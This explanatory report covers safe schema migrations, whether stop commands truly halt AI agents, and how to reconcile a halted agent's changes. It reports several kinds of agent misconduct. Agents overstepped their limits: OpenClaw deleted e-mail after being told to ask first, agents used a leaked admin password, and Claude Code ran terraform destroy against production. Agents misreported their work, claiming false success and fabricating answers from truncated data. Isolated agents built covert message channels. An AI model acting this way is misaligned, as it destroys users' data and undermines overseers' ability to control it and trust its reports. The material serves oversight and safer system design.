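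They illustrate the danger with an index, a separate list that lets a database find rows quickly. Suppose Google's engineers add an index on subscription prices, and server A has the new schema while server B still has the old one.

1. Server A adds subscription 42 at $11.00. It also adds the index entry "$11.00: subscription 42".
2. Server B deletes subscription 42. It knows of no index, so it leaves the entry in place.

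The index now contains an orphan, an entry for a subscription that no longer exists. A report that counts $11.00 subscriptions from the index alone overcounts them. Finishing the deployment, so that every server has the new schema, doesn't remove the orphan.

F1 avoids this by taking a new index through two intermediate states:

| State of the index on a server | Adds entries? | Removes entries? | Uses the index for reading? |
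|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No | No |
| Delete-only | No | Yes | No |
| Write-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At any time, the servers may all be in the same state or split between two neighbouring ones. While some are in the absent state and others are in delete-only, no server adds index entries, so none can be orphaned. By the time the first server reaches write-only and begins to add entries, every other server is at least in delete-only and will remove a row's entry when it deletes the row. Once all servers are in write-only, a backfill adds entries for the rows that existed before. Servers start to read the index only after the backfill is complete.

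The orphan appears if the engineers skip delete-only, because a server that adds index entries then runs beside one that doesn't delete them. If they skip write-only, a delete-only server can add a subscription without an index entry, and a public server that searches the index won't find it. The database CockroachDB (2015) adopted the same states, and its design document forbids moving directly from delete-only to public.

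The rule needs a way to stop outdated servers. Each F1 server holds a lease on its schema, typically for several minutes, and must reread the current schema to renew it. A server that can't renew its lease shuts itself down. The process that makes the change waits at least one lease period before moving to the next state. Writes also carry a deadline, so that one sent under an old schema can't take effect much later. With these rules, a change without a backfill takes 10 to 20 minutes. An F1 server that misses a change soon stops working, so F1 doesn't rely on technicians remembering to update each server, as Knight did when it copied new code to its servers.

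Rae and colleagues call a step between two schemas safe if operations under either one keep the data valid under the other. Because the definition is symmetric, a step that is safe forwards is also safe backwards. If the migration halts between states, the data stay valid however long the halt lasts, and engineers can continue the migration or reverse it. Writing out this theory also exposed two subtle bugs in the system Google was already running.

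F1's backfill has to be resumable and idempotent, because Google can't expect a job of that size to finish in one run. It reads the rows as they stood when the backfill began and skips any row that a user has updated since. Skipping those rows is safe because every server is already maintaining the new index.

In the price migration, writing both columns corresponds to the write-only state, because servers write to the new column but do not read it yet. The delete-only state has no obvious counterpart, since an ordinary database deletes a whole row at once, including columns the server doesn't know about. That state would matter if the company moved prices to a separate table. An outdated server that deleted a subscription would then leave its price record behind, unless the database deleted such records automatically.

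### Migrations at Stripe

Stripe, a payments company, used expand-and-contract to move merchants' legal details from two tables into a new one. Heaton (2015), in *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe*, describes how its engineers started writing to both the old and new tables, then spent a few days checking that the data agreed. They checked again after the backfill. They then switched reads to the new table with a flag they could turn off instantly, and waited several more days.

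The next step stopped writes to the old columns and deleted those columns, so the migration could not be reversed after this point. Much old code still referred to the deleted fields, but it kept working because Stripe's engineers had automatically redirected those references to the new table. They logged each use of an old reference, replaced it, and removed the redirection only after 2 to 7 days with no new log entries.

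That waiting time would not reveal a program that runs once a month. A company moving subscription prices should wait at least one full billing cycle, and preferably until any quarterly or annual report that reads the old column has run.

*Online Migrations at Scale* (Xu, 2017) describes how Stripe later used a similar sequence on hundreds of millions of subscription records. In Willison's (2023) summary, engineers wrote to both tables, changed the code that read the data, changed the code that wrote it, and removed the old data last. They compared the tables by running both reads in the live system and looking for differences, according to danielavornic's notes, *4-Phase Migrations (Dual Writing)*. This checks the data that customers request, but it misses any subscription that nobody opens during the test, which a comparison of every row would cover.

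### Tools that keep both forms in step

Several tools now automate much of this, including Xata's *pgroll*, an open-source program for PostgreSQL. It has separate commands to start, complete and roll back a migration. The start command adds the new column and backfills it in batches of 10,000 rows by default. It also installs two triggers, small programs that the database runs at every write, to copy changes between the old and new columns, one in each direction.

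The engineer supplies the two conversions. For the price migration, one would turn text into a number and the other would turn the number back into text. *pgroll internals* (Farries, 2023) gives an example of a table with 100,000 users, about half of whom lack a description. The new version of the table requires one, so the forward conversion generates text such as "description for user_1" for the new column. The old column remains empty for those users, so a rollback removes the generated text.

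During the migration, pgroll gives old and new programs different versions of the table. Both versions have a column called `description`, which pgroll maps to the appropriate underlying column. Triggers also protect against a server that was missed when the new program was deployed, because the database copies the value even if the program doesn't use the new column. Dual writes made by the application don't provide this protection.

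The rollback command works until the engineer completes the migration. Completing it removes the old column, and Xata tells users to do this only when no program still uses the old version. In terms of the seven-stage scheme, pgroll keeps writing to both columns until the end, then stops writing to the old one and drops it in a single step. This leaves only one step that the engineer can't reverse, which is easier to guard than two. However, if new programs store something that the backward conversion can't fit into the old column, rolling back deletes it along with the new column.

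### What it costs

Every write does more work while both forms are in use. Rae and colleagues compared F1's logs from 19 schema changes with its logs from the rest of a period of about ten weeks. The median write took 179 milliseconds during a change and 107 at other times, an increase of 67%. The slowest 1% of writes became about 11% slower, and the median read only 3.5% slower. Administrators chose when to apply changes, so the two periods may also have differed in other ways, but a backfill across a whole database could plausibly slow writes this much.

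Migrating in stages also takes much longer. A single command that changes a column's type might run for minutes, while the seven stages require several deployments with days of observation in between. Stripe has since built a platform that moves databases with less manual work. Although copying the data still takes time, InfoQ's *Stripe's Zero-Downtime Data Movement Platform Migrates Petabytes with Millisecond Traffic Switches* (2025) reports that switching traffic to the new database typically takes milliseconds.

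Dual writes also make the code harder to follow. Heaton calls Stripe's setup, where saving one record silently saved another, "by far the most awkward part of the process". After all the data had moved, Stripe needed another round of logging and corrections to remove this setup.

These drawbacks should end with the contract stage, but some teams never reach it. Once programs read the new column, finishing the migration makes no difference to customers, and other work seems more urgent. In slides on running migrations, lethain lists "finish" as a separate task, alongside reducing risk and giving teams the tools to migrate. Lethain recommends tracking progress to 100%, reminding teams that lag behind, and doing the remaining work for them if necessary.

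A migration that stops just after reads switch to the new column is safe only while everybody remembers that it is unfinished. Suppose the company forgets, and a year later an agent is told to raise prices by 10%. It finds a column called `price_text`, which still holds current prices, and updates it directly in the database. All 100 slices succeed, but no customer pays more because the billing program reads `price_number`. Database triggers would have copied the new prices across, but dual writes in the application's code don't apply to an agent that bypasses the application. If a company has to leave a migration unfinished, it should record in the schema which column is authoritative.

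### Agents that write migrations

AI agents can quickly write the code for all seven stages, which removes some of the work, but they may not do so. Mashraki (2026), in *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database*, argues that agents have learned the safe patterns but won't apply expand-and-contract unless something forces them to. Mashraki works on Atlas, a commercial tool that enforces it, and offers illustrative cases without measurements, though the cases are realistic. In one, an agent adds a value to the middle of a list of order states in a MySQL database. The one-line change passes every test. In production, MySQL has to copy a 600 GB table on a 1 TB disk, and the server stops accepting writes when the disk is full. Adding the value at the end of the list would have been instant.

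boringSQL makes the same point more generally: the SQL that models write is correct as a piece of language, and the hard part is knowing which locks it takes and whether it rewrites the table. A test database with 40 rows can't show this. Atlas therefore checks each migration against rules for the particular database and returns the problems to the agent, which can then write a safer version. It can also check a condition on the live database just before a migration and refuse to run if the condition fails. In the price example, a useful condition before the switch of reads would be that no row has an empty or differing `price_number`. Vaughan (2026), in *Database Schema Migrations with Codex CLI*, describes a version of these checks packaged for OpenAI's coding agent.

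Some older commands skip all the intermediate stages. A "push" command changes the database to match a description of the tables in the company's code. Prisma, which makes such a tool, warns that the command deletes any data that no longer fit. If an agent replaced `price_text` with `price_number` in that description and pushed it to production, the tool could delete the old column and create an empty new one. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that, because agents kept wiping production databases, Prisma 8 has no command to reset a database and verifies every step of a migration.

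A company can also give its agents database accounts that can't drop anything, which protects the old column only if the agents can't reach a more powerful account. Mashraki recommends that only the migration tool's account be able to change the schema. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents limited accounts but left an administrator's password in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly to make a schema change that its own account did not allow. One model did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. The models were small enough to run on local hardware, so the rates are weak evidence of how the stronger models that companies use for this work would behave.

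Another of their results is relevant to the contract stage. In 215 of the 392 trials in which agents permanently destroyed protected data, they destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task asked them to remove everything that was not on a list of tables in use, and the list omitted the backup. Agents also deleted it when asked to free disk space. During a migration, `price_text` can look just as unnecessary once programs stop reading it, although the company would still need it to reverse the migration.

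Mashraki considers it an unsolved problem to tell whether an old column is still in use. A tool can detect that a migration deletes a column, but some of the programs that read the column may run where the tool can't inspect them. Stripe's engineers logged every use to find out. An agent could do the same, and could also rename the column for a billing cycle before dropping it. Any forgotten program that still used the column would then fail with a clear error, and renaming the column back would restore every value.

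## Does telling an agent to stop end its work?

Expand-and-contract keeps a system safe after a halt only if the work has actually stopped. A stop command has to pass from a person to the harness, then to the tools the harness has started, and often on to other agents and remote services. Work can continue at any of these layers after the screen shows "cancelled".

### Stop messages sent as conversation

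In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her e-mail. It started deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. A screenshot shows the agent trying to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list, while Yue asks what it is doing.

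Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" e-mails. A researcher quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said it deleted the entire inbox.

Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when the harness replaces older conversation with a summary to fit the model's context limit. She had first tried the agent on a small inbox, and her real one was much larger. If the harness itself had blocked unapproved deletions, compaction would have made no difference.

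Her stop commands probably failed instead because OpenClaw did not recognise them as commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the documentation had listed "/stop" and six single words, such as "stop" and "abort", for ending a run. The harness presumably passed any other message to the model as conversation. A release soon after the incident added more phrases, including "stop openclaw" with exclamation marks and "do not do that". The phrase must still be the whole message, so "stop deleting my e-mails" might still not work.

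Messages to the model can also arrive late. Joshi describes harnesses that hold a message typed during work until the next turn, and others that deliver it at the next step. A turn is all the work between a person's message and when the agent hands back control, so the whole price rise could be one turn. In that case, a harness that holds messages until the next turn would deliver "stop" after slice 100, while one that delivers them at the next step would do so after slice 38. A stop button should therefore act on the harness directly, without waiting for the model.

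### Tools that are already running

Joshi's list of stop conditions also includes a hook (a small program attached to the harness) and a cap on output. Joshi argues that once a harness has accepted a stop, for whatever reason, it should not start any new tools or send any new requests to the model.

Joshi's own harness passed its tests of that rule, but it did not reliably stop tools that were already running. In all three trials, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change anyway. The harness waited for it to finish, then exited with code 0, which normally means success. In another test, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its 3-second limit, but the command kept running and made its change.

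These results come from one mode of a single harness, which Joshi built and tested alone, so they can't show how common the fault is. The fault would be easy to miss in the price example. Someone who checked the billing service just after the stop would count 374,200 new prices. A little over a minute later there would be 380,000, but the agent's history would still list slice 38 as aborted.

Ending a tool properly means ending its whole process group, which is the command and any programs it has started. That prevents new writes from the tool's computer, but it can't cancel requests already sent.

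### Approval pauses and parallel tool calls

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and the harness may run them at the same time. Suppose the company requires approval for price changes, and the agent requests one for slice 38 together with an e-mail announcing it to those customers. The harness pauses for approval. The company would probably expect the e-mail to wait too, so that nobody hears about a price rise that it then rejects.

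In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) uses "barrier assumption" to mean the assumption that while a run is paused, cancelled or timed out, none of the actions under that control takes effect. Khan tested it on six frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, using small scripted workflows without an AI model. LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK can ask for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step took effect while the run was paused for approval. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

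This happens because these frameworks suspend only the branch that contains the approval request. Other work in the same step continues, and in Khan's tests it finished before anyone could approve or reject the request, so refusing faster would not have helped. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as an approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

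How often this matters depends on how often models combine calls in this way. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks that were known to encourage it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

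Whenever a model requested an action needing approval together with a harmless lookup, the action went through. Models may request this combination much less often in everyday use. On a separate benchmark of customer-service tasks, two models made 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, and none also included a harmless lookup. But when a task naturally contained two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but the gap is in the frameworks, and a company can't rely on a model's behavior to close it.

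Cancellation had a similar weakness. When Khan cancelled runs while a tool was working on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel), the tool's change still took effect in all five Python frameworks. The same thing happened in Temporal, an engine for long-running programs, when the task did not send regular "heartbeats", because Temporal delivers cancellations only in reply to them. The OpenAI Agents SDK sensibly refuses to set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. Some frameworks also repeat earlier actions when a paused run resumes, which a later section covers.

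Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before the tool carries it out. It holds actions that need approval, drops them if a person rejects them, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write took about a millisecond longer. SoundGate works only if every write goes through it. A tool that a developer forgot to connect would bypass it, unless the operating system also blocks the tool's direct access to the network. SoundGate can't recall a write it has already released, so it wouldn't settle the 3 unanswered writes in slice 38.

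### Helper agents and background work

An agent told to stop may already have started other agents or background commands. Joshi's harness passed a test in which stopping a chat also stopped its helpers, but other systems offer less control. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after a stop. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations.

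Other agents may also keep acting on what the stopped agent produced. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a smart-home service in which one agent gave an assistant a faulty device schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. Blocking the faulty agent's output then still let through an average of 13 wrong lamp commands per run, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Stopping the whole team prevented the wrong commands but also ended the service. Their own system, AIRLOCK, records what each agent has read and blocks only the actions that the bad data could have affected. It let through no wrong lamp commands and left an unrelated automation agent running. In the price example, a helper might already be writing invoices from the new price list, and those would continue after slice 38 was stopped.

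New agents can also take up what the stopped ones were doing. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials for a package repository to exchange messages. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, which about 1,200 agents used. A halt like this should therefore also remove the access that made the behaviour possible.

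AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) suggests a simple check. A tester starts a tool that writes to a test database after three seconds, cancels the run after one second, and watches the database and the list of running processes for four more seconds. Any write or surviving process means the stop was incomplete. For the price rise, the tester should also run the check with several tools and helpers active at once, since a single tool might stop correctly even if several running together would not.

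### What remote services promise

If a remote service does the work, the harness can only send it a request to stop. Two common standards define how to make that request: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to one another.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, but it may ignore the message if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. Over a web connection, a client cancels by closing the response stream, and servers must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. If a laptop loses its network connection during slice 38, the server could therefore cancel the slice even though no one pressed Stop.

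The server should also send no response to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. That makes sense for a search whose results are no longer needed, but for a write it discards useful information. Suppose slice 38 is a single MCP call to a tool that then contacts the billing service. The service has acknowledged 4,200 writes, but the tool doesn't report this to the harness after the cancellation. The harness now has 10,000 unknown outcomes for the slice instead of 3. A tool that makes bulk changes should keep a record that the harness can retrieve after a cancellation.

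MCP also has an extension for longer jobs, in which the server returns an identifier that the client uses to check progress. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, a task can still show "working" and later "completed". The extension allows clients to stop tracking a task as soon as they have sent the cancellation, but a client that changes prices should keep the identifier and continue checking until the task reaches a final status.

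A2A offers no stronger guarantee. Zhan and colleagues quote its rule that an agent will attempt to cancel a task but that "success is not guaranteed". They also found no A2A command for cancelling every task at once. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, states only one effect, that the client should expect no more updates about the task. This could look the same to the client whether or not the work has stopped.

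Stronger promises would be hard to keep, because many programs have no safe way to interrupt code from outside. The Model Context Protocol library for Ruby never forces a tool to end. It gives the tool a cancellation marker, which a long-running tool has to check itself. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for communicating with agents, makes cancellation optional because a program that does one thing at a time can do little to respond to it.

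### Killing or draining

Killing a tool ends it immediately. Draining lets it complete a defined piece of work, such as the current slice, before it stops. There is also a middle course, in which the tool sends nothing new but waits for answers to what it has already sent. If the stop arrives after 4,200 acknowledged writes in slice 38, the three choices leave these results:

| Choice | New price | Unknown | Old price |
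|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the tool | 374,200 | 3 | 625,797 |
| Send nothing new, wait for 3 answers | 374,200 to 374,203 | 0 | 625,797 to 625,800 |
| Drain to the end of slice 38 | 380,000 | 0 | 620,000 |

The last two rows assume that the billing service answers every request, and the last one also that it accepts every change.

Draining is usually right for a routine stop, such as a lunch break, planned maintenance or a nearly exhausted budget. At two minutes per slice, finishing the rest of slice 38 takes about 70 seconds and leaves no individual subscriptions to investigate.

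If the new price is wrong, the middle course works better than draining, provided the tool checks for a stop between writes and somebody still trusts the tool. An immediate kill is right when nobody trusts it any more, for example because it is changing the wrong customers' prices or ignoring the stop. After a kill, somebody has to settle the 3 unknown outcomes.

A drain also needs a deadline, since a stuck tool would otherwise never stop. a2akit's *Cancellation* describes a small A2A library that combines the two methods. The worker checks a flag at convenient points and stops if it is set. If the worker doesn't stop in time, the library cancels it by force. For the price rise, a four-minute deadline would give a normal slice plenty of time to finish. The OpenAI Agents SDK similarly lets a user cancel some runs immediately or after the current turn, according to Zhan and colleagues.

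Draining can still leave one customer with two prices, as in the earlier example of the business customer with 40 subscriptions. The company can prevent this by putting all of a customer's subscriptions in the same slice.

### Fencing off late writes

Even after a kill, the 3 unanswered writes may still be in flight, and the sender's records can't show whether the service has accepted them. A worker that has lost its connection may also keep running because it never received the stop. Fencing handles both problems at the receiving end, where the resource rejects writes from a worker whose permission has expired or ended.

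One common method gives each run a number higher than that of any earlier run, and the worker includes this number in every write. Suppose the price rise is run 7:

1. The billing service accepts writes numbered 7 or higher.
2. A person stops the run, and the company raises the minimum to 8.
3. One of the 3 delayed writes arrives with the number 7, and the service refuses it.
4. The company later starts run 8 to finish or undo the price rise, and the service accepts its writes.

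The fence ensures that the outcomes of the 3 writes can no longer change, but it doesn't show what those outcomes are. Anyone who now looks up one of those subscriptions and finds $10.00 can rely on that price. Without the fence, the delayed write could still change it to $11.00 a minute later.

The service has to check the number and store the price in one indivisible step. Otherwise a write could pass the check just before the minimum rises and take effect just after. In AIRLOCK, every outside action and every stop command must take the same lock, so each action happens either before the stop or after it.

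A worker could confirm that it may write, freeze for a minute, and send the write after somebody has stopped the run, so checking its own permission is not enough. The write deadlines in Google's F1 database guard against this. Like F1, AIRLOCK uses leases, and it holds back new and pending actions at any site whose lease has run out. This stops a site that has lost contact with the rest of the system, but it also means a network fault can interrupt healthy work.

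A fence works only once it reaches the resource. In the main tests by Zhan and colleagues, a control command to the busiest site took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile. The price tool changes about 83 subscriptions a second, so roughly 190 more customers could get the new price in that time. In an overload test with 63 agents, the system could not confirm containment in any of 22 runs, and in 21 of them wrong actions took effect after the alert. So the network and the central log can limit how quickly a stop takes effect, even if the model and the tools respond correctly.

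If an outside payment provider doesn't support run numbers, the company can give each run its own access key and revoke that key when it stops the run. The provider should then reject new requests from that run, but it may still complete requests it had already accepted.

### The European requirement for a safe halt

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include many that are used for hiring and credit scoring.

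This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

An agent that changes subscription prices would not normally count as high-risk, but the Act's wording is still useful here because it specifies a safe state as well as a halt. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the developer has to define one for each system. For the price rise, a reasonable definition would be that no process or request can still change a price, and that the billing program produces a correct invoice for every customer. Killing the tool doesn't achieve either condition by itself. Fencing off the run would prevent further price changes, and keeping each customer's subscriptions in one slice and draining that slice would make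 the invoices correct.

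## How can anyone tell which items were changed?

Once the halted price rise can make no more changes, somebody has to find out which of the 1,000,000 subscriptions have the new price. Engineers call this reconciliation, which means comparing the intended changes with what the system now contains. Asking the agent is the easiest method but can give a wrong count, because the agent answers from the tool replies in its history. If the harness recorded slice 38 as aborted, the agent may report 370,000 changed subscriptions when at least 374,200 have changed.

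### Reports of success and wrong records

An agent can report a change it didn't make, even when nothing interrupted it. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks an AI support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and confirms the request, but leaves the booking's special requests field empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment that compares the records an agent leaves behind with the correct ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to test models on 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance, banking support and consulting. A simulated customer supplied details when asked, and each model tried every task 20 times from the same starting records. After each attempt, a program computed a hash of the database (a short value that depends on its whole contents)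 and compared it with the hash of the correct result. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its attempts.

They also worked out how many failures a simpler check would have missed. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed:

| Signs of success | Share of failed attempts that had them |
|---|---|
| The agent declared the task done and asked no further question | 84.9% |
| It had also made a tool call that changes records | 80.9% |
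| In addition, the last tool reply contained no error | 67.2% |

These are shares of the failed attempts, so they don't directly give the chance that a tidy ending is misleading. But only 41,827 attempts succeeded, so even if all of those had all three signs, 56% of the attempts with all three signs failed. That 56% includes attempts by some weak models, and many of the tasks involve complicated company policies, so a simple price rise should go wrong less often.

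In one of the failures, an employee wanted more access to an internal program. The tool returned an error because the employee already had basic access, but the agent told the employee it had made the upgrade. A report can also be true but leave out the problem. According to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, one model changed a hotel booking without the required manager's approval in 15 of 20 attempts, then told the traveller it was done.

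Asking a second model to read the transcript doesn't help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, and agents that wrongly claim success write such messages.

### Incomplete data that looks complete

An agent can read the system again instead of relying on its history, but it may not notice if the read is incomplete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied this with 30 tasks that used real files, small databases and a local web server. Each run targeted one tool call with one of nine faults, such as a timeout, a refusal or a truncated result. Every task had another route to the answer. The study ran four models three times under each suitable fault, for a total of 2,100 runs, and compared their final answers with the correct ones.

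| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In another experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only the reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply gave partial data and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal, so the misleading content seems to be the cause.

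The models were fairly small or old, but DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still did so in 27.2% of its runs with incomplete data. The 38.3% may be too low, since in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

Instructions to be honest help only if the agent can see that something failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with a failed tool call. Asking the models to be transparent reduced the share of false success reports from 22.8% to 9.3%. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, the fabrication rate on incomplete data was still about 40% with a similar instruction. Having a stronger model monitor the agent reduced it only to 32.1%. The monitor stepped in after errors, and truncated results don't produce errors.

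An agent that counts changed subscriptions could easily get a wrong total. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because it never returned more than 20. Stripe's search can return a total, but Stripe warns that it is accurate only up to 10,000. Repeating the read may not help. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests agents on faults that return a normal-looking wrong answer every time.

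Adding up the counts exposes many of these errors, because the changed, unchanged and unknown subscriptions must total 1,000,000. If a tool stops counting at 10,000, the agent will find 10,000 subscriptions at $11.00 and 10,000 at $10.00, which leaves 980,000 missing. An ordinary program should check the total, so that nobody depends on the agent to notice the gap.

### A mark for each changed subscription

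Before the price rise, every subscription cost $10.00. If nobody else ever changed a price, a search for $11.00 would find the changed ones. But customers and staff keep working after a halt. By the next morning, the company might have these four subscriptions:

| Slice | What happened | Price | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent raised the price, and a support worker restored the old one after a complaint | $10.00 | run 7 |
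| 20 | The agent raised the price | $11.00 | run 7 |
| 60 | The agent never reached it, but the customer moved to an $11.00 plan | $11.00 | none |
| 75 | Nothing | $10.00 | none |

The subscription in slice 5 looks untouched and the one in slice 60 looks changed, judging by price alone. If the company finished the price rise on that basis, it would cancel the concession in slice 5. If it rolled back instead, it would undercharge the customer in slice 60 by $1.00.

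The mark avoids both mistakes. It is an extra field with the number of the run that changed the price, in this case run 7. The tool has to store the price and the mark in one write:

```sql
UPDATE subscriptions
SET price = 11.00, price_run = 7
WHERE id = 42;
```

With two separate writes, a halt between them could leave a new price without a mark.

Suppose that one of the 3 unanswered writes in slice 38 took effect. A complete read then finds 374,201 subscriptions with the mark and 625,799 without it. The marked ones have changed. An unmarked one might still change if a late write arrives, so its status depends on what else the company knows:

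| When the company reads the marks | Changed | Unchanged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fencing off run 7, knowing only that it stopped in slice 38 | 374,201 | 620,000 | 5,799 |
| Before fencing off run 7, with a list of the writes sent | 374,201 | 625,797 | 2 |
| After fencing off run 7 | 374,201 | 625,799 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues likewise don't treat a missing effect as proof that a request failed. Their recovery system has a separate "unknown" result for requests whose outcome can't be determined.

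A subscription whose price the agent raised twice, to $12.10, would have the same mark for run 7 as one raised once, so the check should read the price as well. The agent probably wouldn't mention the error. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that agents claimed success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated a write. Effects outside the database need their own check, because a customer with the correct price and mark may still have received two e-mails about the price.

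### Counts and checksums

A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. The company would still count 374,201 marks if slice 12 had 500 too few and slice 60 had 500 too many. Counting the marks in each slice would expose both errors. Slices 1 to 37 should have 10,000 marks each, slice 38 should have between 4,200 and 4,203, and slices 39 to 100 should have none.

Counting records doesn't show whether their values are right. Of the failed attempts in ThinkingBox, 78% left a wrong value in some field, but only 57% left the wrong number of records. Raising subscription prices, for example, doesn't change the number of subscriptions. The hash comparison flagged 99% of the failures, as expected, since it was also the main test of whether an attempt had failed.

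A company can use the same technique on each slice if it has a copy of the prices from before the run. A program works out what the slice should now contain and computes a checksum, a hash used to detect differences. It then computes the checksum of the live prices. If the two match, all 10,000 prices are almost certainly as expected. If they differ, the program compares the slice item by item. In the example, slices 5 and 60 would fail the comparison because of the concession and the change of plan. Somebody could then look at those two subscriptions without searching the other 19,998 in those slices.

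### The DataTalks.Club deletion

HashiCorp's program Terraform creates cloud resources, such as servers, databases and networks, from a written description. Early prototypes marked resources with tags to identify them, but HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that not every resource supports tags. Terraform instead keeps a state file that links each part of the description to a real resource. According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform uses this file to decide what to change.

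On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club after a mix-up between two state files. The club's course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He then let the agent run Terraform. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to create them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some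 of them, so the account now held both production resources and duplicates.

He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the production resources.

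The agent then wrote that it couldn't finish the deletion this way and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this was logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates. The command should have removed only the duplicates if it had used that evening's state file, but it used the older one and deleted the production database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database's automatic backups disappeared too.

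Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS found a backup that he couldn't see in his own account. The recovery took about 24 hours. One restored table held 1,943,200 rows, but Grigorev gives no count from before the deletion, so we can't tell from that number alone whether the table is complete. The last backup he knew of was made at 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion. If AWS restored that one, any homework submitted in between would be missing.

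Grigorev calls the incident his fault. He admits he forgot the state file, let the agent run commands he should have reviewed, had too little protection against deletion, and relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. He also ignored the agent's advice to keep the two sites separate.

The agent made errors of its own, although Grigorev doesn't list them that way. It had received the old state file for comparison but used it as a replacement. It also switched from deleting particular duplicates to deleting everything on a list, apparently without checking the list's contents. HashiCorp warns users not to edit state files by hand, because a change could lead Terraform to destroy infrastructure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* describes the same sequence, but it relies on Grigorev's post and a news article, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

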